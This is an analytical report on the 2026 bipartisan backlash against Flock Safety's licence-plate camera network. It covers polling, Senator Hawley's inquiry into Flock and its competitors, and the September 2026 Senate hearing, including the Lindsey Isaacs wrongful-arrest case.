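Massie said federal taxpayers should not have to "fund the surveillance state". Burlison spoke of the Fourth Amendment and taxpayers' dollars (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, *Reps. Massie, Burlison Introduce Legislation to Defund Surveillance State Cameras*, 2026). Self said Americans do not lose their right to privacy "just because of new technology or artificial intelligence" (Office of Rep. Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces the PRIVACY Act*, 2026). Stutzman thought the cameras amounted to "too big government".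 In these statements, the danger comes from the state, and Flock is just a contractor it uses.

Fox Business' *'None of the government's damn business'* (2026) reports that DeSantis gave reasons of both kinds in the same news conference. He first said that a driver's trip to Buc-ee's, a chain of very large petrol stations, was "none of the government's damn business". Then he asked where the data was going. He argued that a company can make some money selling cameras but much more selling people's data, and that nobody was making sure it didn't. He offered no evidence that Flock sells drivers' data, only a suspicion that a company would be tempted to. Hawley made a related complaint in his letter, that Flock's internal policies were the only safeguards Americans had.

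Boebert is harder to classify. Her style is populist, but her complaint in April was only about the government, specifically federal investigators and the databases they keep.

In a Vox article quoted by Reason, Caitlin Dewey wrote that critics on the right usually attack the cameras as government overreach, while those on the left link them to corporate surveillance, racist policing, abortion and immigration. If that is right, Hawley and DeSantis had adopted part of the left's case. Hawley's criticism of Flock as a company was closer to Wyden's than to Massie's.

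The reasons politicians give show which arguments they expect voters to accept, even when those aren't their real reasons. In 2026, Republicans evidently thought that "government is watching you" would persuade voters more than an attack on a business.

### Republican politicians and Republican voters

The polling company YouGov asked Americans in September 2025 whether they would support police use of plate readers in their communities. In that survey, 45 per cent were in favour and 33 per cent were against, including 20 per cent who were strongly against. The rest were undecided. When YouGov asked again in the last week of August 2026, support had fallen to 38 per cent and opposition had risen to 46 per cent, including 31 per cent who were strongly against, while 17 per cent were unsure. The second survey had 20,000 respondents, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans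 Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*.

Opposition to plate readers among Republicans had risen only from 29 to 33 per cent, including 20 per cent who were strongly opposed. Assuming Republicans make up roughly three in ten American adults, opposition among everyone else must have grown by about 17 points. Most of the change in public opinion on plate readers therefore came from outside the Republican Party, even though its politicians were turning against them.

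In September 2025, YouGov (2025) also asked 8,832 adults whether their local government should share plate records with federal agencies for immigration enforcement. If the answers are listed in YouGov's usual order, from strong support to strong opposition, a combined 40 per cent were in favour and 45 per cent were against. Some Americans who accepted the cameras therefore already opposed this use of them.

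Other polls differ a good deal, partly because they asked different things:

- In July 2026 Cygnal (2026), a Republican polling firm, found 56 per cent support for plate readers, with 61 per cent among Republicans and 56 per cent among Democrats.
- CivicScience found 43 per cent in favour and 36 per cent against. Republicans were the most favourable group, at 59 per cent.
- In a September survey of 1,435 adults, the National Policing Institute found 54.4 per cent opposed and 34.6 per cent in favour. Yet nearly 60 per cent would keep programmes that already exist, as Police1's *Survey* (2026) reported, and many said that better safeguards would increase their support.
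- A poll of 1,000 registered voters on 10–14 September found opponents 23 points ahead, with 17 per cent unsure, which means about 53 per cent against and 30 per cent for. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026), a progressive group's report on it, called "MAGA Republicans" the only partisan group that leaned in favour, by 46 per cent to 40. Among all Republicans 55 per cent were concerned about the cameras.
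- In Wisconsin, 63 per cent of registered voters called Flock cameras an unacceptable violation of privacy, according to Styf (2026), in *Poll*. The pollsters had first told them that Flock's 120,000 cameras let the company and police track vehicles, which probably raised the figure.

About six in ten Republicans supported plate readers in Cygnal's poll when Self and Burchett introduced their bills, so the House Republicans were not following a majority of their party's voters. They may have been listening to a minority that cared more. By August, a fifth of Republicans were strongly opposed, and people who feel strongly are the ones who call their congressman's office or go to council meetings.

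The governors, by contrast, acted in the last days of August, after more Americans had come to oppose plate readers than support them. Abbott needed the votes of independents as well as Republicans, and he could respond to this shift with little risk because few Republicans were likely to desert him over a pause in grants.

Republican voters may have followed their politicians in turning against Flock. Navigator found 40 per cent opposition among MAGA Republicans in mid-September, compared with the 33 per cent YouGov had found among all Republicans about two weeks earlier. But Navigator asked about "Flock cameras" and YouGov about plate readers, and by then the name Flock had a bad reputation of its own. Only a repeat of YouGov's question would show whether Republican opinion had changed.

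### Why it happened in 2026

No single explanation covers both the House members who acted in the spring and the governors who acted in August.

Distrust of federal agencies best explains why the House members turned against Flock. In June, 19 House Republicans voted with Democrats against a short extension of Section 702 because it had no warrant requirement. According to the Washington Times, they included Massie, Boebert, Self, Crane, Clyde and Burchett, who were all the Republicans behind the April and July bills that the newspaper described. Self and Perry had also appeared in a video in which the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, demanded changes to the law. In the video, Ralph Norman of South Carolina said, "If they can spy on a member of Congress, they can spy on you," according to the Office of Rep. Cloud's *‘Don’t Spy on Me’*. For this group, Flock was a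 new example of surveillance they already opposed, and both July bills mainly targeted federal agencies and federal money.

That can't be why Abbott cut off state grants or why DeSantis cleared the cameras from state highways. The misuse cases explain the governors' decisions much better. Both cited an officer who had allegedly used the system to watch people, and Florida's transport department listed "reports of misuse" among its reasons. The cases are a weak explanation for the much broader bill that Massie and Boebert introduced in April, when few people outside the campaign groups were counting stalking cases.

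Republicans moved quickly because of the election campaign. National Journal's *What the Flock is up with these cameras?* (2026) described candidates for governor as "tripping over themselves" to benefit from the backlash. In Michigan the Republican nominee, John James, said the right to privacy was "non-negotiable", and his Democratic opponent also wanted privacy protected. In a Michigan race for the House, the Democrat William Lawrence called the cameras the most un-American thing he could imagine. A spokesman for Tom Barrett, the Republican incumbent, replied that Barrett was already co-sponsoring a bill against them, according to PBS.

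Barrett's answer shows how electoral competition spreads a position. Once one candidate attacks the cameras, the other has to defend a system that many voters dislike or oppose it too, and opposing it is easier. NPR's *Flock cameras draw opposition from across the political spectrum* (2026) found candidates of both parties opposing the cameras in several states. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, said he would welcome a bipartisan bill to ban Flock cameras there. But DeSantis was leaving office and had no race of his own to win, so electoral competition cannot explain every politician's opposition.

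Hostility to AI probably helped, although the evidence for this is weaker. A Texas poll at the start of September found that voters opposed both data centres and Flock-style cameras (Ardary, 2026, *Texas voters split on top races, oppose data centers and Flock-style cameras*). Axios noted that some congressional candidates were adding Flock to their speeches about AI and data centres, and DeSantis warned of a "digital AI surveillance state". People who resent a local data centre may well resent the cameras too, since in both cases a technology company arrived without asking residents. But the people who oppose data centres may not be the same people who oppose the cameras, and their reasons may differ. Politicians seem to have drawn on hostility to AI more in describing the cameras than in deciding to oppose them.

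Gun owners had another reason to object, because cameras outside a gun shop or shooting range could produce something close to a list of gun owners without anyone having to register. Since 1986 federal law has barred the government from using its gun-sale rules to set up a national register of gun owners, but many of them suspect officials of wanting one anyway. The fear has some basis, since the Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that immigration agents had got police to scan number plates at gun shows in southern California. The ACLU of Indiana included a gun show in its toolkit, clearly thinking the example would persuade conservatives. But the House sponsors led with the Fourth Amendment rather than the Second, so the fear of lists looks like a supporting argument.

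The clearest example of the change is Calvin Callahan, a Republican in Wisconsin's legislature who had sponsored a bill to give out grants for Flock cameras. By October he was planning a hearing on them. He said that what lawmakers had bought as "a targeted public safety tool" had become far more invasive, and he mentioned misuse, mistaken stops and access to data. These concerns had all been in the news that summer, and he didn't mention federal spying, which suggests that Republicans who turned against Flock later had different reasons from Massie's.

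### The older alliance on surveillance

Republicans and Democrats had worked together against surveillance for more than a decade before Flock became an issue. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. On 24 July the House voted on an amendment to end funding for the collection, proposed by two Michigan members, the libertarian Republican Justin Amash and the liberal Democrat John Conyers. It failed by 205 votes to 217, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favour and the leaders of both parties against.

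Massie, then in his first full term, voted for it. The next year he and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, won a House vote of 293 to 123 to stop warrantless searches for Americans in Section 702 data, but Congress dropped the measure from the final spending law. In April 2024 a warrant requirement for those searches failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. In the Senate, Mike Lee, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, continued to work together on surveillance and sponsored another bill in 2026.

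The alliance that had opposed the NSA's collection of phone records supplied some of the people who took up the issue of Flock, above all Massie and Wyden, and their main argument. Defenders of the NSA said that collecting the records did no harm until somebody looked at them, and the alliance replied that a judge should then decide who may look. The same reply applies to a database of number plates. The Flock-Off Act would cut off money, as Amash and Conyers had tried to do. The Perry–García amendment failed, as theirs had, when senior members of both parties voted it down.

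But the alliance had almost always fought federal agencies. Its members had little experience telling county sheriffs what to do, and conservatives who distrust the FBI often admire their sheriff. The alliance also had no particular quarrel with business. In 2013, the phone companies were handing over records under secret court orders, so few people saw them as mainly to blame. Flock chose to build its database and sells access to it, which gave Hawley a company to investigate.

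## Hawley's inquiry and the companies' defence, August and September 2026

Two Arizona communities dropped Flock on 26 August, the day Hawley wrote to Langley. In one of them, Tempe, police had used the cameras to help solve crimes, and the city's monthly audits had found no misuse, according to Fortune (2026). But the mayor, Corey Woods, said "the risk of misuse is too great."

Hawley wanted Congress to take the same risk seriously. He made his case over eight days in a letter to Flock, an article for the conservative news site The Daily Wire, and letters to three of Flock's competitors. He reused much of the wording, and each time he added that he wanted the police to have the tools to catch criminals.

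### Abuse, mistakes and money

Senator Josh Hawley began the letter his office published with people who had searched Flock's network for their own purposes. In St. Charles County, Missouri, an audit had found a civilian police employee running personal searches, and the department ended its contract with Flock in August. In Milwaukee, an officer who tracked his girlfriend had typed "investigation" as his reason every time, and Flock's audit systems had not caught him.

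He then cited mistakes. The Florida woman who spent 13 days in jail had faced eight felony counts, and prosecutors took seven months to dismiss them. A California police department had found that 71 per cent of its alerts were wrong. The Los Angeles police had dropped Flock after an audit showed that in two months officers had stopped 161 vehicles wrongly flagged as stolen.

In his last complaint, he wrote that Flock's $8.3 billion valuation brought "enormous pressure to find new commercial applications" for what the cameras record.

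These examples are less one-sided than Hawley made them sound. In St. Charles County a safeguard worked, though late, and Benzinga's *Josh Hawley Demands Answers From Flock Safety* (2026) credited Flock's own audit tool with catching the employee. In Florida the software found cars that matched a description, but investigators decided to arrest the owner of one of them. Hawley had no incident to support the commercial complaint. Flock says it does not sell the data and that police departments own it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley opens investigation into 'unprecedented' scale of Flock surveillance* (2026).

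A camera can be very accurate and still produce mostly wrong alerts, so the figure of 71 per cent also needs careful reading. Suppose 40,000 cars pass a camera, which correctly flags the four on a hotlist and wrongly flags ten others. It has made a mistake about only one car in 4,000, but ten of its 14 alerts, or 71 per cent, are wrong. An alert can also be wrong because nobody has taken a recovered car off the list. Hawley didn't name the department or say how many alerts it had counted. He also didn't say how many stolen cars the Los Angeles police had correctly stopped in the same two months. Still, an alert that is usually wrong is a poor reason to stop anyone, let alone at gunpoint.

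Much of Hawley's evidence came from Reason, the libertarian magazine that mocked his bill against autoplay in 2019. The footnotes he added to his later letter to Axon (Hawley, 2026) show that the Milwaukee case, the 71 per cent figure and the Los Angeles stops all came from a single August article in the magazine.

### "Congress never authorized the network"

Hawley's most quoted line was that Congress "never authorized the network your industry has built". This is a weak legal point, because companies can sell cameras, and towns can buy them for their police, without permission from Congress.

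Two days later, Hawley (2026) made the argument more carefully in *Hawley Op-Ed*, published in The Daily Wire. He wrote that Congress had set no rules for the data and that it was unsettled whether older statutes or the Fourth Amendment limited its use. "I don't know if Flock has broken the law," he admitted. His office went further when it introduced the article, saying that Flock's data collection "potentially violates existing laws".

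He also wrote to Langley that the company's internal policies were "in practice, the only safeguards" for hundreds of millions of Americans. That is an exaggeration, since Virginia restricts sharing plate data with police outside the state and Illinois forbids using it for immigration enforcement. It is closer to the truth in states without such laws, where most limits come from Flock and the police departments.

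Hawley cited a precedent from 1761, when the Boston lawyer James Otis challenged writs of assistance in court. These writs gave British customs officers almost unlimited authority to search for smuggled goods. Hawley wrote that Otis objected to "open-ended authority without any limiting rules", not to searches as such. The comparison is imperfect, because customs officers could search almost anywhere, while Flock's cameras photograph cars in public. But it fits Flock's network search, where an officer can look up any driver in the country by typing a word or two as the reason.

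But Otis was fighting officers of the state, whereas Hawley ended his article by arguing that the public should make the rules through its laws, instead of leaving them to "venture capital funds, AI executives, or big tech companies". He made the same argument in his 2021 book. His list omits police chiefs and sheriffs, who choose to buy the cameras and decide who may search them.

His complaints are easier to compare when set beside the evidence he gave for each:

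| Complaint | Whose power | Evidence Hawley gave |
|---|---|---|
| Police staff search for personal reasons | Police | St. Charles County, Milwaukee |
| Police act on false alerts and loose descriptions | Police, relying on the company's software | Florida, California, Los Angeles |
| Private policies take the place of law | Company | Congress has passed no rules |
| Investors want new ways to profit from the data | Company | Flock's valuation |
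| People abroad may handle the data | Company | Press reports that gig workers in the Philippines classified it |

Hawley directed his harshest language at the companies, although his best evidence concerns what police did. Focusing on the companies helped him politically, because he could call for limits on a police tool and still present himself as a friend of the police. But it left his argument incomplete, because making the network's owner behave better solves only part of the problem if officers misuse it.

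### Ten questions and twelve requests for documents

Hawley's demands to Axon came with an annex of ten questions and twelve requests for documents, most going back to January 2021. According to Axios, his letter to Flock had much the same list, covering any known or suspected misuse since 2021 and files on accuracy, security, contracts, revenue and investors. Hawley defined "document" broadly enough to include source code, board minutes and disappearing messages on Signal.

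The most useful questions would test whether the safeguards work:

- How many confirmed cases of misuse did the company know of in each year, and who found each one first: the company, the customer or somebody else?
- Does a search go ahead if the officer leaves the reason blank or types only "investigation"?
- Has the company checked whether users can get round its limits on the purposes of a search?
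- How often do alerts turn out to be wrong?
- Can the company track individual people by their faces or bodies?
- Does it link its records to data from brokers, or has it ever tested data taken in a security breach?

Hawley also asked about lobbying, political contributions and any investor with more than 5 per cent of the company's shares, requests that few police officers would worry about.

Several of the questions cover issues that Ron Wyden had raised a year earlier. Wyden had shown how often officers gave no reason except "investigation", and he and Raja Krishnamoorthi had complained about weak login security, which Hawley asked about too. But Hawley's annex leaves out immigration and abortion, the examples that had kept Republicans away in 2025.

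He also left out their most intrusive request, for a record of every nationwide search that mentioned abortion or immigration agencies. Hawley asked for documents about misuse but not for the search logs, so he would learn about abuse a company already knew of or suspected, but probably not about abuse it had missed. He didn't ask how often the cameras help solve crimes either, although he accepted in The Daily Wire that they can. Without that figure, a senator can't judge how much a stricter rule would hinder criminal investigations.

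Flock had 13 days to answer, until 8 September, and its three competitors had until 16 September. A request for every contract with every government customer would be hard to meet in two weeks, especially for Flock, which had more than 5,000 police agencies as customers. Hawley probably didn't expect to get everything, and he invited the companies to discuss the scope with his office.

### Why the competitors got letters

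The letter to Axon is dated 2 September, and Hawley's office announced all three letters the next day. Axon, based in Scottsdale, Arizona, is best known for Tasers and police body cameras. Motorola Solutions, of Chicago, and Verkada also sell plate readers. "Flock does not stand alone in this industry," Hawley wrote to Motorola's chief executive, Greg Brown, in a letter reproduced in *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026).

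Hawley accused the three companies of building large networks of their own that intrude on everyone's privacy, but every incident he cited involved Flock. He also complained that "little-known corporations" had intimate knowledge of Americans' lives, although Motorola is a well-known company.

There was still a good practical reason to include Flock's competitors, because if Congress restricted only Flock, police departments could keep the same kind of surveillance by switching suppliers. Some places that left Flock did buy from another company. Denver announced in February that it would leave Flock and planned a one-year contract with Axon. Its police and the mayor's office still believed that plate readers made the city safer, according to Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026). Longmont, also in Colorado, moved to a competitor too. Stanford University chose Genetec, according to 48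 Hills' *It's not just Flock* (2026). Genetec was not among the four companies Hawley questioned. His letters don't mention any of these changes, but he had already written in The Daily Wire that safeguards "must apply to every company".

Critics of the cameras had questioned all summer whether switching from Flock to another company would help. "You're just replacing one color of camera for another," Matthew Guariglia of EFF said in NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. The security expert Bruce Schneier also doubted it would help (Schneier, *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company*, 2026).

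Switching to Axon might even make the problem harder to see, and people are less likely to protest against cameras they haven't noticed. Guariglia thought Flock had attracted so much anger partly because people had learned to recognise its cameras. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* pointed out that Axon advertises cameras that fit on an existing streetlamp and blend in with their surroundings.

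Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that a "significant number" of agencies wanted to move to his company, and credited Axon's work on privacy. Axon would not tell NPR how much business it had gained. Langley said Flock would add seven times as many customers in 2026 as it lost. He also said Denver's choice puzzled him because Axon works with ICE. Axon has several multimillion-dollar contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for products that include Tasers and body cameras. But Langley's remark doesn't show that Axon let ICE search a city's plate records, which is different from selling it Tasers.

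Verkada had the best grounds to object to Hawley's letter. A spokesperson told Roll Call that there was no national Verkada network and that customers "can only access the data in their own systems". If so, Hawley's central complaint, that companies pool local records into a national database, does not apply to Verkada, although his questions about accuracy, retention and tracking people still do.

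### Customer control, logs and deletion

Flock's spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, told Axios that the company appreciated the chance to explain its technology and would answer Hawley's questions directly. Its public defence relied on a few claims it had been making for more than a year.

One of Flock's defences is that its customers are in control. In March a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Flock could adapt its system to "any community or any state's local laws and local values". The spokesperson gave the example of San Francisco and Oakland, where local rules prohibit using plate readers for immigration enforcement, and added that cities removing the cameras were doing themselves a disservice without solving the problems that worried them.

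This answer is fair for a city's own officers but much weaker for officers from elsewhere. A customer could make its own employees choose a reason from a fixed list but could not make outsiders do so, as Wyden had pointed out. The new limits on offences that Flock promised in August should stop some careless searches, but not an outside officer who is willing to lie.

The claim that customers control the data would also make those customers, mainly police departments, responsible for most of the misuse. Hawley mostly blamed the company for failing to stop them. Neither Hawley nor the company had much to gain from saying plainly that some police departments had supervised their staff badly.

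Flock's second defence is the permanent log of searches. Langley himself used the logs in August 2025 to find out what federal agencies had done in the trials that Flock had wrongly denied. The logs evidently work as a record, but they don't stop a search, and somebody has to read them. Tempe left even though its monthly audits produced the best result Flock could ask for. An audit can show that a city's own officers have behaved, but the mayor was worried about what someone might do later.

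The third part of the case is deletion. The seven-day default that Flock introduced in August reduces how much of a driver's past an officer can reconstruct, though customers can still choose to keep records for longer. But in *Carpenter*, obtaining seven days of phone-location data was enough to count as a search. Although camera records differ from phone-location data, a seven-day limit does not by itself defeat the argument for a warrant.

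### How much crime do the cameras solve?

Flock says its cameras have aided roughly a million police investigations and helped to find around 10,000 missing people. Even if the true figures are only half as high, the cameras have helped many people. The best-known case is the 2025 shooting at Brown University, which killed two students and injured nine other people. NPR reported that Flock was credited with helping to track the suspect.

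In these figures, "aided" covers both a case in which a photograph led straight to a kidnapper and one in which an officer checked a plate but would have found the car anyway. Many missing people come home without any help from a camera. To know how much crime Flock solves, one would need to know how many of the million cases would otherwise have gone unsolved, and Flock's totals don't measure that. A fair test would compare the share of crimes solved in similar towns with and without the cameras, or in the same town before and after. The many cities that switched their cameras off in 2026 have made such a comparison easier.

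Flock's cameras scan vehicles about 20 billion times a month, which is roughly 20,000 monthly scans for each of the million investigations that Flock says they have ever aided. Almost none of the records will ever matter to the police. Flock could correctly reply that nobody knows in advance which car will matter, but Hawley's point was that the other drivers had done nothing wrong.

Searches are also much more common than successes. EFF's data covered 11.4 million nationwide searches in six months, more than eleven times the number of investigations Flock claims for its whole history. One investigation can take dozens of searches, so the gap does not mean that most searches were wasted. Flock holds the search records and works with the police departments that know how each case ended, so it is well placed to publish a success rate for each type of crime, which would be much more persuasive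 than a total.

Hawley accepts that cameras can find stolen cars and missing children, so even a high success rate would not settle his dispute with the companies, which is about who should set the rules. Evidence of solved crimes may not always persuade cities either. Tempe's mayor accepted that the cameras had helped and removed them anyway.

### The police on both sides

Not all police forces supported Flock. The St. Charles County and Los Angeles departments had ended their contracts after audits. Jacksonville's sheriff stopped using plate readers altogether, while Tampa's acting chief continued to call them important.

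Some police leaders wanted both the cameras and stricter rules. In Arizona, where Surprise, Chandler and Pinal County had cancelled Flock, Michael Pooley, the police chief of Apache Junction, told FOX 10 Phoenix, "We want guardrails." He wanted officers to know that they would answer for any misuse. This was close to Hawley's position, though Hawley's language about venture capital and AI executives might suggest a wider gap. Denver's police would also have agreed that the technology was worth keeping. Much of the disagreement among police was about which company to trust and how closely to supervise officers, rather than whether to photograph cars at all.

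FBI Director Kash Patel defended the cameras before the Judiciary Committee in the week before the hearing. He said that local authorities put them up and that they collect information "where there is no reasonable expectation of privacy". He also said the FBI worked with those authorities case by case and had no "rolling-access". He cited the Brown University shooting and the pursuit of child predators, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras controversy set for Senate hearing* (2026).

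Patel stated the law with more confidence than the courts had. Most rulings supported him, but nearly all came before *Chatrie*. His assurance about case-by-case access is also hard to reconcile with the FBI's plan to pay for a nationwide plate-reader system.

### The chief executives stay away

On Friday 18 September, Hawley announced a hearing for the following Wednesday and said he had invited Langley, Smith, Brown and Verkada's Filip Kaliszan. All four declined, according to his office's *Press Releases*. Verkada said that Kaliszan could not attend but that the company was giving the subcommittee information. The other three companies did not respond when Roll Call asked about the invitation, according to its article *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026).

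Five days is short notice for a chief executive, which may explain some of the absences. But Flock had known about the inquiry for almost a month and didn't send anyone else. Flock had little to gain from answering hostile questions under oath, on television, next to a woman who was wrongly jailed after a search of its network. Langley could also make his case in writing without being interrupted.

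He did so in a letter, parts of which Hawley read aloud at the hearing. Flock agreed that Congress should create a federal framework for the cameras, so Flock and Hawley now both wanted a national law, though not necessarily the same one. Flock might find one set of federal rules easier to manage than a growing number of cancelled contracts and state restrictions.

Langley made other statements that helped Hawley more. According to *How do you solve a problem like Flock?* (Crimmins, 2026), he said that Flock did little to oversee how customers used its database and that they could store images as they saw fit. He also wrote that it was "possible to search for humans in images taken by Flock cameras". Flock said on its website at the time that its cameras were "not designed to search for people".

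Flock told Crimmins that the remark applied to its other cameras, not to its plate readers. Users could search for visible details such as glasses or shirt colour, but not for a particular face, and the system blocked searches by race or skin tone. The company said it had demonstrated this to Hawley's staff and explained the difference.

That distinction matters because finding everyone in a red shirt is much less powerful than recognising one person wherever they go. Hawley left it out when he presented the sentence as an admission. He also exaggerated when he said of the databases, "There are no controls on them", since users need a login and every search leaves a record. But the website was misleading too. It said the cameras were not designed to search for people, although Flock sold a way to search for them by their clothes. According to Crimmins, the company first acknowledged this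 ability in the letter, which makes it the inquiry's clearest discovery.

Hawley could have tried to subpoena the companies to produce more, but Axios reported that he would need the agreement of the subcommittee's Democratic leadership, which in practice meant Durbin. That was a smaller obstacle than usual, because Durbin shared many of his concerns about the cameras. Up to mid-October, Hawley's office had announced neither a subpoena nor a second round of demands to the four companies. It announced a bill instead, a week after the hearing. Hawley soon moved on to hacking by AI agents, with another hearing and an invitation to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who didn't reply.

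## The Senate hearing of 23 September 2026

The subcommittee's hearing was called "Always Watching: Flock's Nationwide AI Surveillance Network". The chief executives did not attend, and all five witnesses were critics. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Always Watching* (2026) lists them as a "wrongfully accused driver", a sheriff, a cybersecurity engineer, and counsel from the ACLU and the Institute for Justice.

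"I'm sure we're all in the database," Hawley said. Figueroa reported that Hawley's main worries were personal privacy and the presumption of innocence. Lindsey Isaacs, the driver, had come to talk about what happens when investigators forget that presumption.

### The black Durango and the maroon one

On 4 October 2025, a Dodge Durango SUV made an unsafe lane change on Interstate 4 in Volusia County, Florida. The lane change set off a chain of collisions involving motorcycles and other vehicles, according to *Tesla Saves Owner From Prison*, a post on the blog The Civil Rights Lawyer. The crash killed three people and injured another, and the Durango drove off.

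A Flock camera about three miles west of the crash had photographed the black Durango of Isaacs, a 23-year-old from Palm Coast. The Florida Highway Patrol first identified her car through that camera, according to WFTV's *Lindsey Isaacs calls license plate readers dangerous at Senate subcommittee* (2026). A radio station's report, *Flock Announces Security Changes To Cameras After Backlash* (2026), says a camera alert flagged her car. That wording is probably imprecise, because there is no obvious reason her plate would have been on a hotlist. Investigators more likely searched for Durangos near the crash.

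Most of the other evidence pointed away from her, as Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) explained:

| | The car in the crash | Isaacs's car |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dodge Durango | Dodge Durango |
| Colour | Maroon, according to a witness and the paint on a vehicle it hit | Black |
| Plate | A partial number from the witness | A different number |
| Place | At the crash | About three miles west |
| Damage | It had hit another vehicle | None visible, according to Reason; consistent with the crash, according to investigators |

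Isaacs also had an alibi and a receipt showing where she had been. Police impounded her car anyway and arrested her in April 2026, six months after the crash. Accounts differ on whether they arrested her at her home or while she was trying to get the car back. She faced eight felony charges, including three of vehicular homicide. She told the senators that she spent three days in solitary confinement and ten more in another maximum-security unit.

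Prosecutors had dropped every charge against Isaacs by late May, when Reason wrote about the case. The seven months mentioned in Hawley's letter therefore fit the time since the crash, not the time since her arrest. Her lawyer had used a time-distance analysis, which works out how far a car could have travelled from a known place in a given time. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers three miles in a little over two and a half minutes, so a photograph with an exact time can rule a driver out. If the lawyer worked from Flock's photograph, it helped to clear Isaacs after first making her a suspect.

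### A correct photograph and a wrong conclusion

Investigators drew the wrong conclusion from a correct camera record. Isaacs testified that the camera "captured my vehicle a few miles from the scene". The letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office published in August lists the case among errors and false positives, and senators at the hearing speculated that inaccurate information from the cameras could lead to more false accusations, but neither the letter nor the senators identified anything that the camera got wrong.

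A match on model and place is weak evidence. Suppose one car in 500 is a Durango, and cameras near a crash photograph 10,000 cars that evening. A search for Durangos then returns 20, of which at most one caused the crash. Police would have good reason to check all 20 for damage and fresh paint, but little reason to arrest any one owner. The driver who fled may also never have passed a camera, in which case none of the 20 is the right car.

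Investigators had some excuse for doubting the witness, who could have misjudged a colour at night. But the paint on the struck vehicle was physical evidence, and both it and the partial plate suggested that Isaacs was not involved.

In some wrongful stops, a camera seems to have misread the plate. Congress could address such errors by requiring accuracy tests or by making officers compare the photograph with the alert before they act. Neither rule would have helped Isaacs, because a camera that made no errors would have produced the same photograph.

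A warrant requirement probably wouldn't have helped her either. Investigators were looking into three deaths and a fleeing driver, so many judges would have let them search nearby cameras. A judge might have objected that they were looking for a type of car rather than a particular suspect. But a warrant wouldn't have changed how they interpreted the results.

Requiring police to find independent evidence before they arrest someone because of a plate-reader match would address the error directly. Investigators would have had to explain the paint and the partial plate. Roll Call did not include this requirement among the remedies it reported from the hearing.

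Deleting records sooner could even harm someone in Isaacs's position. Police usually save the records that seem to support their case, and the system deletes the rest. If the Florida cameras kept records for 30 days, a common period, any other records from that evening, perhaps including one of a maroon Durango, were deleted five months before her arrest. Lawmakers who want quick deletion could require police to keep all the results of a search that leads to a charge.

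The case still counts partly against the network, because without the cameras investigators might never have heard of Isaacs. The more cars a network photographs, the more innocent drivers will happen to fit a description. Isaacs called the technology "dangerous", and her case supports that if the danger includes what police do with a long list of possible suspects.

### The sheriff who ended his contract

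Ross Teeple, the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, was the only police officer on the panel. On 5 August he had told county leaders that Fourth Amendment concerns outweighed any benefits of the cameras, according to *Pinal County scraps Flock camera contract over 'serious Fourth Amendment concerns'* (Weiss, 2026). *Pinal County cancels Flock Safety contract over privacy* (Cree, 2026) described the cancellation as a decision not to renew the contract.

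In Washington, Teeple also accused Flock of dishonesty. Some of his constituents worried that people could be identified from its images, so he asked the company. He testified that Flock dismissed the concern and told him the resolution was too low for anyone to recognise a person. Teeple said he was looking at pictures in which he could recognise people. "There was just too much disinformation from them and dishonesty," he said, according to Figueroa.

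This is one customer's account of a private conversation, and Flock did not respond to Figueroa's outlet. A sheriff might recognise a neighbour in a picture when a stranger would not, and a person recognising someone is very different from software matching faces. But Teeple had asked about the pictures, and if he could recognise people in them, the answer he got was wrong. His account also fits Langley's admission, in the letter Hawley read aloud that day, that users could search Flock's images for people.

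Teeple's experience provides some of the best evidence in favour of the cameras. About a week after he announced the end of the contract, a hit-and-run driver injured a boy in his county. Blasius (2026), in *Pinal County sheriff*, reported that Teeple called Flock "instrumental" in finding a suspect. The Florida case was also a hit-and-run, and the contrast between the two suggests that the value of a plate search depends heavily on what investigators do after they get the results.

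Neither Figueroa nor Roll Call reported Teeple telling the senators about the boy. Mentioning him would have made the sheriff's testimony more persuasive, because it would have shown that Teeple had considered what he would lose by giving up a tool that worked.

### Why the network grew

Chad Marlow of the ACLU blamed the recent growth of plate readers on venture capital and AI. He argued that investors had no special interest in public safety but expected that plate readers could produce windfall profits at a large enough scale. To get those profits, he said, the companies needed more cameras, longer data retention and more sharing between customers. His footnotes cite Flock's March 2025 announcement that it had raised $275 million. He said that because Flock sold mostly to one police department at a time, a national network "crept up on us slowly and silently".

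That last point is persuasive, since a town council deciding whether to buy 20 cameras has little reason to debate a national system. The claim about investors is only part of the explanation. Venture capital helps a company build and sell cameras, but somebody still has to buy them, and in Texas a state agency had helped police do so. Marlow's account also implies constant pressure to keep data for longer, yet Flock had cut its default retention period to seven days the month before, so public anger can evidently outweigh that pressure, at least for a while.

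Marlow said that AI software could now make a strong guess at whether someone was an immigrant or a gun owner, but he did not show that police had used Flock in this way. The known abuses mostly involved much simpler searches, such as an officer repeatedly looking up a former girlfriend's plate. AI makes Marlow's predictions plausible, but a warrant requirement or better auditing would have addressed many of the abuses that had already happened.

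Marlow thought the worst effect would be on people the police never investigate. The driver in his Alcoholics Anonymous example might stay away from meetings for fear that the government would find out, or that an insurer would and raise his premiums. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because no one records the meetings people skip. It can happen only if drivers know about the cameras, so the publicity of 2026 probably made it more likely.

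Marlow's first cause, investors, is the more important one for the alliance because it is closer to Hawley's complaint about venture capital than to the libertarian case most House Republicans had made.

### A warrant for old records

Alasdair Whitney, legislative counsel at the Institute for Justice, brought the most detailed proposal. That month the firm had released a revised model bill, a text that legislators can adapt and introduce. As Roll Call described it, the bill has four main parts:

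- In most cases, officials would need a warrant before they looked at historical location data, meaning records of where a car has been.
- Their use of contemporaneous data, which shows where a car is now, would have limits of its own.
- Agencies would face restrictions on sharing location data.
- The bill would limit how long anyone could keep the records.

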